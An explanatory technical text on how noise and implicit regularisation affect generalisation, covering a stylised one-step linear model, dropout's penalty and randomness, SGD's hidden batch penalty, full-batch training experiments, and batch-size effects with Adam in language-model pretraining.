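Each input has one signal coordinate with variance γ and d nuisance coordinates with variance 1. The label is the signal coordinate divided by √γ, so a perfect linear predictor exists, but the learning algorithm is not given the signal's direction. Suppose the training set is a single example with signal coordinate √γ, label 1, and a nuisance part v of squared length d.

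One gradient step from zero, with learning rate η, sets the weights to η times the training input. The prediction for that input is η times its squared length, or η(γ + d), so the training error is

E_train = (η(γ + d) − 1)²

Now take a new example with label y and nuisance part z. The model predicts ηγy + η(v·z), where v·z is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Since z is independent of v, this sum has mean 0 and variance d. The label y has variance 1, so the expected test error is

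E_test = (ηγ − 1)² + dη²

The first term is the error from giving the signal the wrong strength, and the second comes from the nuisance coordinates. A learning rate of 1/(γ + d) fits the training example exactly, whereas the test error is lowest at γ/(γ² + d). With γ = 1,000 and d = 50,000, the results are:

| Step | Learning rate | Prediction for the training example | Training error | Test error |
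|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact fit | 0.0000196 | 1 | 0 | 0.961 |
| Best step | 0.000952 | 48.6 | 2,263 | 0.048 |

The exact fit is barely better than always predicting zero. The signal supplies only 1,000 of the training input's squared length of 51,000, so 98% of the fitted prediction comes from nuisance values that will not recur, and the model learns only 2% of the signal's proper strength. The best step is almost 49 times as large and learns 95% of that strength. With that step, the nuisance part adds 47.6 to the prediction on the training example, because its values match the ones the model was fitted to, but typically adds or subtracts about 0.2 on a new example.

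The best step is equivalent to a ridge penalty of −49,950. An ordinary, positive penalty would shrink the prediction further and raise the test error, as would adding random noise to the inputs or stopping small-step gradient descent early. So the error helps here by enlarging the prediction, whereas the usual account says that an error helps by acting like noise.

### How many examples the exact fit needs

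For n training examples, Ranade and Sahai assume that all have the same signal coordinate and that their nuisance parts are at right angles to one another. Weighting the examples equally adds up their signals and partly averages out their nuisance parts. The one-example formulas still hold, with d replaced by d/n and η by the total weight on the examples.

The exact fit then recovers a share γ/(γ + d/n) of the signal, which is close to 1 only when n is well above d/γ. The best predictor has a test error of d/(d + γ²n), which is small once n is well above d/γ², a threshold γ times lower. For γ = 100 and d = 50,000, the thresholds are 500 and 5. The exact fit needs 500 examples to reach a test error of about 0.25, and the best predictor needs about 15.

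Between the thresholds, a good predictor must fit its training data badly. Ranade and Sahai proved this for every predictor whose weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, the kind that gradient descent from zero produces. If its test error is at most ε, and ρ stands for γn/d, its training error is at least

(1 − (1 + ρ)√ε)² / ρ²

as long as the expression in brackets is positive. With 100 examples in the same problem, a test error of 0.1 requires a training error of at least 9.6. Always predicting zero would give a training error of 1.

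A single pass of SGD, using each example once, can find such a predictor. The nuisance part of each new example is at right angles to everything the model has learned, so only the signal affects the model's error on that example. Each step multiplies the remaining error in the signal by 1 − ηγ. In a run with γ = 100, d = 50,000, 100 examples and a learning rate η of 0.0002, this factor is 0.98, and after one pass 13% of the signal is still missing. The formulas give a test error of 0.067, compared with 0.048 for the best predictor and 0.70 for the exact fit. SGD's training error is about 24.

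A second pass ruins the result. When an example is used again, its nuisance part is already in the weights, and the step multiplies the error on that example by 1 − η(γ + d), which is about −9. In Ranade and Sahai's run, a learning rate small enough to remain stable over repeated passes steadily reduced the training error but hardly improved the test error. They proved that, in large problems between the two thresholds, one pass at a suitable rate drives the test error towards zero, within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, while the training error grows without limit.

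The learning rate has to be well above 1/(γn), or the model learns too little of the signal, and well below γ/d, or it learns too much of the nuisance. In the run above, these limits are 0.0001 and 0.002. The range widens in larger problems, but training error doesn't help find it, so one has to tune the rate on held-out data.

The model is also highly stylised. Real nuisance features are not exactly at right angles, and every training label here is 1 while the test labels vary. Ranade and Sahai report that the main results still hold in a companion paper, where the training and test data come from the same distribution. They also extend the lower bound on training error to other linear predictors, assuming nothing is known in advance about the signal's direction. A nonlinear combination of several linear predictors can avoid the bound.

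The advantage would disappear if the task were only to classify y as positive or negative. The best predictor is the exact fit multiplied by a positive constant, 48.6 in the one-example case, which doesn't change the sign of any prediction. Both predictors would therefore be wrong on the same 7% of new examples. Even for squared error, the exact fit mainly needs rescaling. Ranade and Sahai show that averaging all but one of the training examples, and using the last one to set the scale, comes very close to the best test error in large problems.

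## Dropout: switching off random units during training

Dropout adds noise to a network by switching off random units at every training step. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012, and it was a standard part of training for most of the following decade. At test time, it also uses an approximation that has sometimes been more accurate than the calculation it replaces.

During training, dropout sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with probability q, independently of the others, and divides the remaining outputs by 1 − q. With q = 0.5, a unit whose output is 3 passes on either 0 or 6, which averages to 3. Each training step draws a new random pattern of zeros, called a mask, computes the gradient with that mask applied, and updates the weights. At test time, no units are dropped.

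Hinton's original version left the outputs unscaled during training and instead multiplied the weights by 1 − q at test time. The two versions are equivalent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that software frameworks now rescale during training.

### The penalty in linear and logistic regression

Suppose dropout acts on the inputs of a linear model. Each input xⱼ becomes xⱼ/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is still xⱼ, and its variance is xⱼ² q/(1 − q). Adding the variance of the prediction to the squared error of its average, as before, gives

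E[(t − y)²] = (t − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)² + (q/(1 − q)) Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

Averaged over the training set, the extra term penalises each squared weight in proportion to the mean square of its input. This is exact for any q. For example, suppose that q = 0.5, so that q/(1 − q) = 1, and that one input is always 1 while another is 1 in 4% of the examples and 0 in the rest. A weight of 5 on the rare input adds a penalty of 25 × 0.04 = 1, the same as a weight of 1 on the common input. Ridge regression would penalise the larger weight 25 times as much as the smaller one. Dropout in linear regression is therefore equivalent to ridge regression after rescaling all inputs to the same mean square.

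Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended this to logistic regression, where the penalty is approximately

½ (q/(1 − q)) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.01 for one of 99%, so a large weight adds little to the penalty if the model's predictions are close to 0% or 100% whenever the input is active. Wager and colleagues call the penalty adaptive because it depends on the data and on the model's predictions.

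The formula also fits the earlier result for weight noise. In these models, dropping an input has the same effect as dropping its weight, so dropout is weight noise whose variance, wⱼ²q/(1 − q), grows with the size of the weight. Multiplying half this variance by the diagonal entries of the Hessian gives the penalty above. This noise is useful in linear regression, unlike weight noise of constant variance, because larger weights receive more of it.

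Dropout's penalty should favour inputs that are rare but informative, such as unusual words in a document. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 informative inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative inputs that were always active. They scaled the inputs to the same expected mean square, so that dropout could not gain an advantage just by rescaling them, and used the best settings for both dropout and weight decay. Over 100 runs with 75 training examples each, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had an active informative input, compared with 66% for weight decay. Over all test examples, most of which contained hardly any usable signal, dropout classified 55% correctly and weight decay 53%.

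Hinton argued that dropout prevents co-adaptation, in which units become useful only in combination with particular other units. This explanation does not fit logistic regression very well. Wager and colleagues point out that the dropout penalty there favours rare inputs that work together with others to produce confident predictions.

### Separating the penalty from the randomness

In a deep network, dropout changes the average loss that training minimises, and it also adds noise to each step, because the step uses one random mask per example instead of averaging over all masks. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated the two effects by drawing k masks per example at each step and averaging the losses. This leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the gradient variance due to the masks by k. If only the change in the average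 loss mattered, the choice of k would make no difference.

They set q = 0.4 and trained LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text step by step. The training texts were Penn Treebank, with 0.9 million tokens (words or parts of words), and WikiText-2, with 2.1 million. The table gives the best perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

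| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Best weight decay | 112.04 | 137.50 |
| Ordinary dropout (1 mask) | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| 8 masks | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| 32 masks | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| 8 masks plus derived noise | 74.49 | 90.87 |
| Derived penalty alone | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Derived penalty plus derived noise | 72.99 | 84.57 |

Dropout beat tuned weight decay by a large margin, which makes it one of the clearest cases of noise improving generalisation. Averaging the gradient over 32 dropout masks preserved most of the benefit, so that part came from the change in the expected loss. The rest, about a third on Penn Treebank and an eighth on WikiText-2, disappeared when averaging removed the randomness, and the more exact gradient of the same objective gave a worse model.

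Wei and colleagues tested this by restoring the noise that averaging over masks removes. If one mask gives gradient noise with covariance C, averaging over k masks reduces the covariance to C/k. The difference between the gradients for two fresh masks has mean zero and covariance 2C, so adding this difference to the update, scaled by √(½(1 − 1/k)), brings the total covariance back to C. With four masks, this returned the perplexity to the level of ordinary dropout, although the added noise cannot change the expected loss.

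They then replaced each effect with a formula. For the penalty, they expanded the loss to second order in the units' outputs hₖ and dropped a term that can be negative, as Bishop had done for input noise. Up to a constant, each layer contributes

Σₖ hₖ² JₖᵀHJₖ

Jₖ lists how strongly each output of the network responds to unit k, and H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. In a language model, the diagonal entries of H are p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of each possible next token. The penalty therefore falls mostly on tokens whose predicted probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. When Wei and colleagues weighted all tokens equally instead, the best perplexity on Penn Treebank was 108.76, barely better than with weight decay.

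To replace the randomness, they calculated the first-order change in the loss that a random mask would cause, and added the gradient of that change to each update. Using this noise with eight masks matched ordinary dropout on both datasets. Using the penalty and the noise together matched ordinary dropout on Penn Treebank and did clearly better on WikiText-2, but made each step seven or eight times slower.

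The replacement for the penalty is less exact than these results might suggest. On its own, the replacement beat the 32-mask version on both datasets, even though averaging over 32 masks should come close to the true expected loss. This is possibly because the replacement was too strong. Wei and colleagues used a coefficient of 2/3, whereas the expansion gives ½ · q/(1 − q), or 1/3.

The benefit of the randomness also depends on the amount of data. On the full WikiText-103 dataset of 103 million tokens, a Transformer-XL language model reached a perplexity of 29.45 without regularisation, 23.39 with ordinary dropout, 23.14 with four masks and 24.12 with the derived penalty alone. Reducing the randomness by using four masks therefore did no harm. Another type of network, the QRNN, also did better on the full dataset with four masks than with one, at 32.74 against 34.24. On a fifth of the data,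 however, the Transformer-XL did worse with four masks than with one, at 47.40 against 46.05.

### Scaled weights against sampled masks

A network with n units that dropout can switch off has 2ⁿ possible masks, each of which defines a smaller network. Dropout is often explained as a way to train all these networks together and average their predictions using little compute. On this account, running the full network once with scaled weights only approximates the average.

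The web chapter *209 Dropout* explains that scaling gives the exact geometric mean of the predictions for a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and two equally likely masks give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The geometric mean for that class is 0.75, after adjusting so that the two classes add up to 1, while the ordinary average is 0.7.

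With hidden layers, scaling is no longer exact for either kind of average. For example, a unit might subtract its second input from its first and replace negative results with zero. If both inputs are 1, the full network gives 0. With q = 0.5, one of the four masks keeps only the first input and doubles it, giving 2. The other three masks give 0, so the average over the masks is 0.5.

This shortcut sometimes classifies better than a good estimate of the average, although one would expect the reverse. In 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues found that scaled weights could outperform averaging over as many as 1,000 sampled masks. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) found that some models classified better with 20 sampled masks than with scaled weights. Chapter 7 of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, summarised in the study notes *Chapter 7.12*, discusses this evidence and concludes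 that the best choice depends on the problem.

The gain from scaling cannot be regularisation, because both methods use the same trained weights. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation with 1,000 masks. More plausibly, the average is not the best possible predictor, because dropout trains the masked networks one at a time and never minimises the loss of their average. For the usual classification loss, averaging the predicted probabilities is at least as good as picking one masked network at random, but it is not guaranteed to be as good as using the full network with scaled weights.

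Wager and colleagues showed that, for linear and logistic regression, choosing the label with the lowest expected loss under dropout gives the same prediction as using the clean inputs, because the penalty dropout adds to the loss does not depend on the label.

### What remains of dropout in very large networks

The penalty may matter much less in larger networks. For a linear model that averages N inputs of size 1, each with a weight of 1/N, the dropout penalty at q = 0.5 is N × (1/N)² = 1/N. With 1,000 inputs, the penalty is only 0.001 because the noise in the individual inputs almost cancels in the output.

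*Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (Maass and Chizat, 2026) proves a similar result for deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to the previous layer's output. It compares dropout with random gradient masking, which runs the full network to compute the gradient and applies the mask only to the weight updates. The masked update is correct on average, so the method adds no penalty. With L layers of M units and independent masks, the difference between the two methods shrinks roughly as 1/L + 1/√(LM), for a fixed dropout rate and length of training. The noise in the network's output averages out, but with q = 0.5 the update to each unit's weights is still either zero or twice its normal size.

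The proof assumes smoother layers than most real networks have. Dropout on the first or last layer also keeps its separate effect however large the network is. In a small experiment on distinguishing handwritten 4s from 7s, the two methods had nearly identical test-loss curves in large networks, and these differed from the curve for ordinary SGD.

This is the opposite of the WikiText-103 result, where the penalty still helped but the randomness no longer did. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns more data and the other larger networks, but they mean that the penalty cannot fully explain dropout at every scale. It is still not known why gradient masking improves test performance. Maass and Chizat mention a partial explanation from earlier work on two-layer networks, which is that masking lets the active units take larger steps without destabilising training. That would improve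 optimisation rather than regularisation.

### Single-pass training and the return of repeated data

Dropout rates have fallen from 0.5 in the original work to 0.1 in BERT and GPT-2, and reports on more recent language models such as LLaMA mention no dropout. These newer models often train on each piece of text only once, so every batch is new and there is almost no generalisation gap for dropout to narrow.

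*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tested whether dropout still helps when a language model goes through its training data only once. The study compared dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 in BERT-base and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models trained without dropout had lower loss on held-out text, did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and did marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A rate of 0.3 did more harm than 0.1. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training, which earlier work had recommended for reducing underfitting, was also worse than using none.

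There is again a reason to use regularisation when text is so scarce that models must train on it repeatedly. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested using no dropout on the first pass and increasing it with each repetition. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes increased the loss on held-out text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After they tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes, larger models were consistently better. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. They estimated that an infinitely large model trained this way would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result without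 the stronger weight decay.

Kim and colleagues tested the actual model averaging that dropout is supposed to imitate, though they did not test dropout itself. Combining just three separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than the 3.43 they estimated for a single model of unlimited size.

Random masking can help even when weight decay is already strong. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both the normal text and a copy with randomly chosen tokens hidden, which is equivalent to dropout on whole tokens. With 100 million tokens of training text, this lowered the held-out loss for all five model sizes and with every random seed. The gain grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. If anything, the comparison favoured the models without masking, because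 they were the ones for which the researchers had tuned weight decay, learning rate and training length. The models with masking reused those settings.

Weight decay had a much larger effect. In a model with 257 million parameters, tuning it along with the other settings lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Evidence on ordinary dropout in this setting is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which stronger regularisation helped a model with 600 million parameters, but it combined a dropout rate of 0.1 with a weight decay of 0.5, so the gain cannot be attributed to dropout alone.

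## Small random batches instead of the exact gradient

Nearly all neural networks are trained with SGD, which estimates the exact gradient over the whole training set from a small random batch of examples. The estimates are right on average, and their variance is roughly proportional to 1/B for batches of B examples, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, SGD with batches of 128 makes 390 updates with the computation needed for one exact gradient.

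That computational saving alone justifies using small batches. Many researchers have also said that the noise in the gradient estimates improves generalisation. The evidence for this depends heavily on how many updates each network gets and on whether the training data is repeated.

### Why large batches seemed to generalise worse

Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, found that large batches could lower accuracy on new data by as much as 5%, even in fairly small networks. The large-batch networks also reached sharper minima, where the loss climbs quickly if the weights move. They explained the accuracy gap by arguing that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while a more accurate gradient lets them settle there. This explanation assumes that flat minima generalise better. The accuracy gap seemed to remain even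 when training continued until the loss stopped falling.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the gap to too few updates instead. In one pass through the data, a network trained with batches of 4,096 gets 1/32 as many updates as one trained with batches of 128. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Hoffer and his colleagues showed that enough additional updates could close the gap completely.

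Hoffer and colleagues also changed how large-batch networks use batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each unit's output by its mean and spread over the current batch. These statistics are less noisy in larger batches, so changing the batch size also changes how the layer behaves. To remove this difference, they calculated the statistics over small groups within each large batch.

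### A penalty hidden in the updates

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a penalty that small batches apply without anyone writing it into the loss. The derivation starts with gradient flow, the smooth path that the weights would follow if the steps were infinitely small. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by

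−η∇L + ½η²H∇L

plus smaller terms. The part with the Hessian H appears because the gradient changes along the way. A single step of exact gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L only. It therefore ends up where gradient flow would have gone on a slightly different loss, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². The gradient of the added penalty is (η/2)H∇L, which cancels the Hessian part.

Now divide the training set into m batches with losses L₁, …, Lₘ, whose average is L. SGD calculates each batch's gradient after the earlier batches have already moved the weights. To second order, one pass through the data moves them by

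−mη∇L + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼ∇Lₖ

Here Hⱼ is the Hessian of batch j's loss. Averaging over all possible orders of the batches turns the double sum into half the sum over all pairs of different batches, which is

½m²H∇L − ½ Σⱼ Hⱼ∇Lⱼ

Gradient flow on L over a time mη would produce the part with m² too. What remains is the effect of a penalty, so the average path of SGD follows gradient flow on

L(w) + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(w)‖²

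The penalty is η/4 times the mean squared length of the batch gradients. It splits into the full gradient's squared length and the variance between batches:

(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖²

Exact gradient descent has the penalty on the full gradient but not the penalty on variance between batches. Suppose training uses two batches and η is 0.1. At one minimum the batch gradients are +3 and −3, and at another they are +0.1 and −0.1. The full gradient is zero at both, so exact descent doesn't favour either. SGD's penalty is 0.225 at the first minimum and 0.00025 at the second, so it favours weights that suit both batches. For small batches, the variance between them is roughly proportional to 1/B, so the strength of this penalty depends on the ratio η/B.

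The errors in the batch gradients average to zero, but they still have an average effect on the path. The penalty comes from applying the batches one after another in steps of finite size, and it doesn't require randomness. Smith and colleagues point out that going through a fixed list of batches once forwards and once backwards has the same effect, to this order of approximation, as averaging over all random orderings.

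Their experiments support the idea that the penalty regularises. The learning rate with the best test accuracy is often higher than the one with the lowest training loss, and training at a low learning rate with the penalty added explicitly matched the accuracy of training at a higher one.

The derivation is much less reliable at ordinary settings. It describes the average path, not any single run, and it requires mη to be small, whereas 390 batches and a learning rate of 0.1 give an mη of 39. The penalty is also zero at any weights where every example's gradient is zero. In a network that can interpolate its training data, it therefore can't penalise one perfect fit more than another, though it can influence which of them training reaches.

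### Full-batch training that matches SGD

If the penalty explains SGD's advantage, full-batch gradient descent with the same penalty added to its loss should do as well. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Earlier attempts to match SGD with very large batches had often failed even after extensive tuning.

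With SGD's usual settings, full-batch training scored about 20 points below SGD. Changes to the training setup then closed the gap in stages. From the third row onwards, each row adds a change to the setup in the row above. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training method | Updates | Training loss | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
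| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 0.0353 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| Explicit penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
| Penalty over blocks of 32 images, not 128 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |
| Reshuffling the blocks on every pass | 3,000 | 0.0024 | 95.91% |

Most of the original gap came from incomplete and unstable training, not from a lack of regularisation. After 300 updates, the full-batch network had a training loss about 300 times that of SGD, so it had not yet learned its training data. Its loss also spiked during training. Gradient clipping shrinks the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 0.25, which prevents very large steps without changing their direction. Longer training and clipping brought the training loss down to SGD's level and recovered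 18.4 of the 20.3 points.

The remaining 1.8 points came with the penalty, while the training loss hardly changed, as one would expect of a regulariser. The penalty was Smith and colleagues' formula, calculated over fixed blocks of images. At the original learning rate, it raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%. Doubling the learning rate, which also doubles the coefficient η/4, raised accuracy further to 95.54%. Without the penalty, doubling the learning rate lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75%.

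The same penalty raised SGD's accuracy only to 95.81%, a gain within the variation between runs. This suggests that the penalty supplied something SGD already had, since a generally useful regulariser would probably have improved both methods. Clipping and longer training were still necessary. Accuracy was 91.08% in a single run without clipping and 86.28% when the fully modified method had only 300 updates.

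The runs in the table still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove this randomness as well, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on the fixed, enlarged dataset. Full-batch training reached 95.11% in a single run, and SGD reached 95.20%. They also checked whether rounding errors might be replacing the noise from small batches. With double-precision arithmetic, full-batch training on the original dataset still reached 95.62%.

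Shuffling made little difference in SGD too. When SGD used the same batches in the same order on every pass, accuracy fell only from 95.70% to 95.25%. Most of that loss seems to come from batch normalisation. In a version of the network that normalises without using the batch, accuracy was 94.44% with fixed batches and 94.55% with shuffled ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

Simple random noise, by contrast, was a poor substitute for batches. The basic full-batch network reached 75.42% accuracy. Adding independent noise to the exact gradient reduced this to 61.41%, while adding noise proportional to the gradient instead raised it only to 79.25%. The test was demanding because the noise would also have had to make up for the small number of updates.

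These results refute the claim that good generalisation requires random batches, but small batches may still have a regularising effect. The explicit penalty still needs the gradients of separate blocks, so the benefit appears to depend on how much the gradient differs between parts of the training set, not on choosing those parts at random. SGD also still needs much less computation. The full-batch method made ten times as many passes through the data, and the penalty roughly doubled the computation per pass.

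The evidence covers only image networks, mostly on one small dataset. With the same settings, the modified method scored 0.3 to 0.4 points above SGD in three other modern networks and 0.5 points below it in VGG-16, an older design that needed a higher clipping limit. On CIFAR-10 without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD at its default settings and 90.07% for SGD with a doubled learning rate. The 0.9-point gap between the last two methods' best results, 89.17% and 90.07%, is more than three times its standard error, so SGD may keep a small advantage there, though the full-batch method was not retuned for this version of the task.

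### An apparent failure of full-batch training

Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, reports a far larger gap. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 reached a test accuracy of 85.52% with batches of 32 but only 32.71% with full-batch gradient descent. Johannsen concludes that randomness plays a critical role.

However, the two networks were trained very differently. To save computation, the full-batch network used only 5,000 of the 50,000 images, with a learning rate of 0.001. Over 80 passes, it made 80 updates, while the small-batch network made about 125,000 with a learning rate five times as high. The full-batch network classified only 36.7% of its own training images correctly, so its generalisation gap was only 4 points. Its low score is not evidence about regularisation, because it had barely started to learn.

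Johannsen's comparison of seven batch sizes is more informative, because the networks were all trained on the full training set and fitted it perfectly. The learning rates were meant to rise in proportion to the batch size but did not at either end of the range.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Ratio η/B | Approximate updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.005 | 0.000156 | 125,000 | 85.52% |
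| 64 | 0.0075 | 0.000117 | 62,500 | 85.47% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.000078 | 31,000 | 84.72% |
| 256 | 0.02 | 0.000078 | 16,000 | 84.74% |
| 512 | 0.04 | 0.000078 | 7,800 | 84.28% |
| 1,024 | 0.08 | 0.000078 | 3,900 | 84.17% |
| 2,048 | 0.1 | 0.000049 | 2,000 | 83.27% |

Accuracy fell by 2.25 points from the smallest batch size to the largest, and with five runs at each size, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The pattern partly fits the penalty described by Smith and colleagues, which depends on η/B for its strength. This ratio was constant between batch sizes of 128 and 1,024, where accuracy fell by only 0.55 points. The two largest drops, of 0.75 and 0.90 points, came where the ratio fell. But the ratio also fell between batch sizes of 32 and 64, where accuracy hardly changed. The number of updates fell along with the ratio, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

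### When training sees each example only once

All these image networks were trained on the same pictures many times. In single-pass training, which is common for large language models, each batch gradient is also an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on new data. There is then no overfitting for noise to reduce, so noise could improve the result only by leading training to better weights.

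In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) looked for such an effect in three settings. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m (5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), a more recent image network on ImageNet, and GPT-2 small on web text. For ImageNet, they imitated fresh data with ten passes over randomly altered images. They compared batch sizes after equal numbers of updates, which isolates the effect of noise but gives runs with larger batches more data.

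When networks trained repeatedly on the same data, larger batches reduced the loss on new data faster at first, but their loss then levelled off and smaller batches overtook them. Larger batches stayed ahead throughout when the training data was always fresh. Early training on repeated data looked much like training on fresh data, so small batches gained their advantage only after the networks had seen the same examples many times.

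Vyas and colleagues tested whether larger batches had done better on fresh data by leading the weights to a better region that noisy training cannot reach. They trained a network with small batches and then switched to large ones. The loss dropped sharply and soon followed the curve of a network that had used large batches from the beginning, usually with a shift in time. Switching from large to small batches had the opposite effect. The noisy networks had apparently been on much the same path as the large-batch ones. Measurements of how much the networks' outputs differed also supported this.

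A quadratic loss shows how noise can raise the loss without changing the path. Take the loss ½cw² and add noise of variance σ² to each gradient. Every update multiplies the average weight by 1 − ηc, exactly as it would without noise. The scatter around that average eventually adds

ησ² / (2(2 − ηc))

to the expected loss. With η = 0.1 and c = σ² = 1, this is 0.026. Batches four times as large would cut it to a quarter, and most of the improvement would appear within ten updates of the switch. Vyas and colleagues proved that in quadratic problems with any number of weights, more gradient noise never lowers the expected loss.

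A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and they acknowledge that noise helps the weights escape a bad minimum in some artificial problems. They also found that weight decay could improve results on fresh data, so some regularisers can help even when there is no overfitting.

Smith and colleagues derived the hidden penalty for a single pass through the data, so it should also exist when every example is new. Perhaps it helps little in that case, because training is already reducing the loss on unseen data. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern with dropout, where the randomness of the masks helped on small text collections but not on the largest.

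### Small batches in language-model training

In language model training, the practical comparison is between batch sizes that process the same amount of text. Small batches do well in this comparison, but for a different reason. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 text sequences and tuning the settings separately for each batch size. All four optimisers they tested reached their lowest loss with the smallest batches.

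This is compatible with Vyas and colleagues' findings. Training on the same text one sequence at a time gives 4,096 times as many updates as training in batches of 4,096. Marek and colleagues suggest that large batches do worse because fewer updates require larger steps, and a gradient predicts the loss poorly far from where it was calculated. They also argue that language-model training usually stops long before the noise becomes the main obstacle. On this account, small batches improve optimisation and do not regularise the model.

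Earlier studies had found that very small batches worked badly, apparently because of poor tuning. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by the typical recent size of its gradient. It tracks this size with a running average of squared gradients, and a setting called β₂ sets the share of the old average kept at each update. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's influence halves in about 14 updates. Those updates cover about 7,000 sequences in batches of 512 but only 14 in batches of one, which makes the average very noisy.

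Marek and colleagues recommend keeping this half-life constant in tokens, which means changing β₂ to

β₂^(B*/B)

when the batch size changes from B to B*. Going from 512 to 1 turns 0.95 into 0.9999. When they repeated an earlier experiment with this rule, batches of 16 and 32 no longer did worse than batches of 128 and 256.

The results for larger models also depend on tuning. With 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with a batch size of one beat a standard configuration with a batch size of 512, but the standard configuration used default settings. With 124 million parameters and a learning rate tuned for each method, the two tied.

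*Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) separated the effect of the amount of training text from that of the number of updates. In a model with 160 million parameters trained on 1.3 billion tokens, SGD matched Adam with batches of 64 but fell well behind with batches of 1,024, which provided a sixteenth as many updates. With more updates, SGD narrowed the gap at larger batch sizes too. Large-batch SGD therefore fell behind because it progressed slowly rather than because it was heading towards a poor solution.

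Changing the batch size during training may work better than keeping it fixed. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) estimated how gradient noise changes as the weights move away from their starting values. In models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the variance of the noise grew with that distance, so they started training with small batches and enlarged them as the weights moved. For the same amount of text, this gave a lower loss on held-out text than either small or large fixed batches, with less than a tenth of the updates that small batches needed. Here noise is a drawback that is more worth accepting early in training than later.

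### How Adam changes the effect of batch noise

The hidden penalty of Smith and colleagues applies to plain SGD. Adam also uses a running average of the gradient itself, governed by a setting β₁, so past batches keep influencing each update in two ways. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, worked out how this memory changes the path of training. For full-batch Adam, the main correction acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, which is an approximate measure of sharpness. Its coefficient is proportional to

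β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this is 9 − 999 = −990. The negative sign means exact gradients push Adam towards sharper regions. Setting β₁ equal to β₂ would remove the effect.

Batch noise adds a positive contribution, which grows with the ratio of the noise scale to the batch size. The noise scale is the variance of the gradient across individual examples divided by the squared length of the full gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the noise is about as large as the full gradient. In the theory, with β₁ fixed at 0.9, raising β₂ strengthens the preference for flat regions when the batch size is much smaller than about twice the noise scale, and weakens it when the batch size is much larger.

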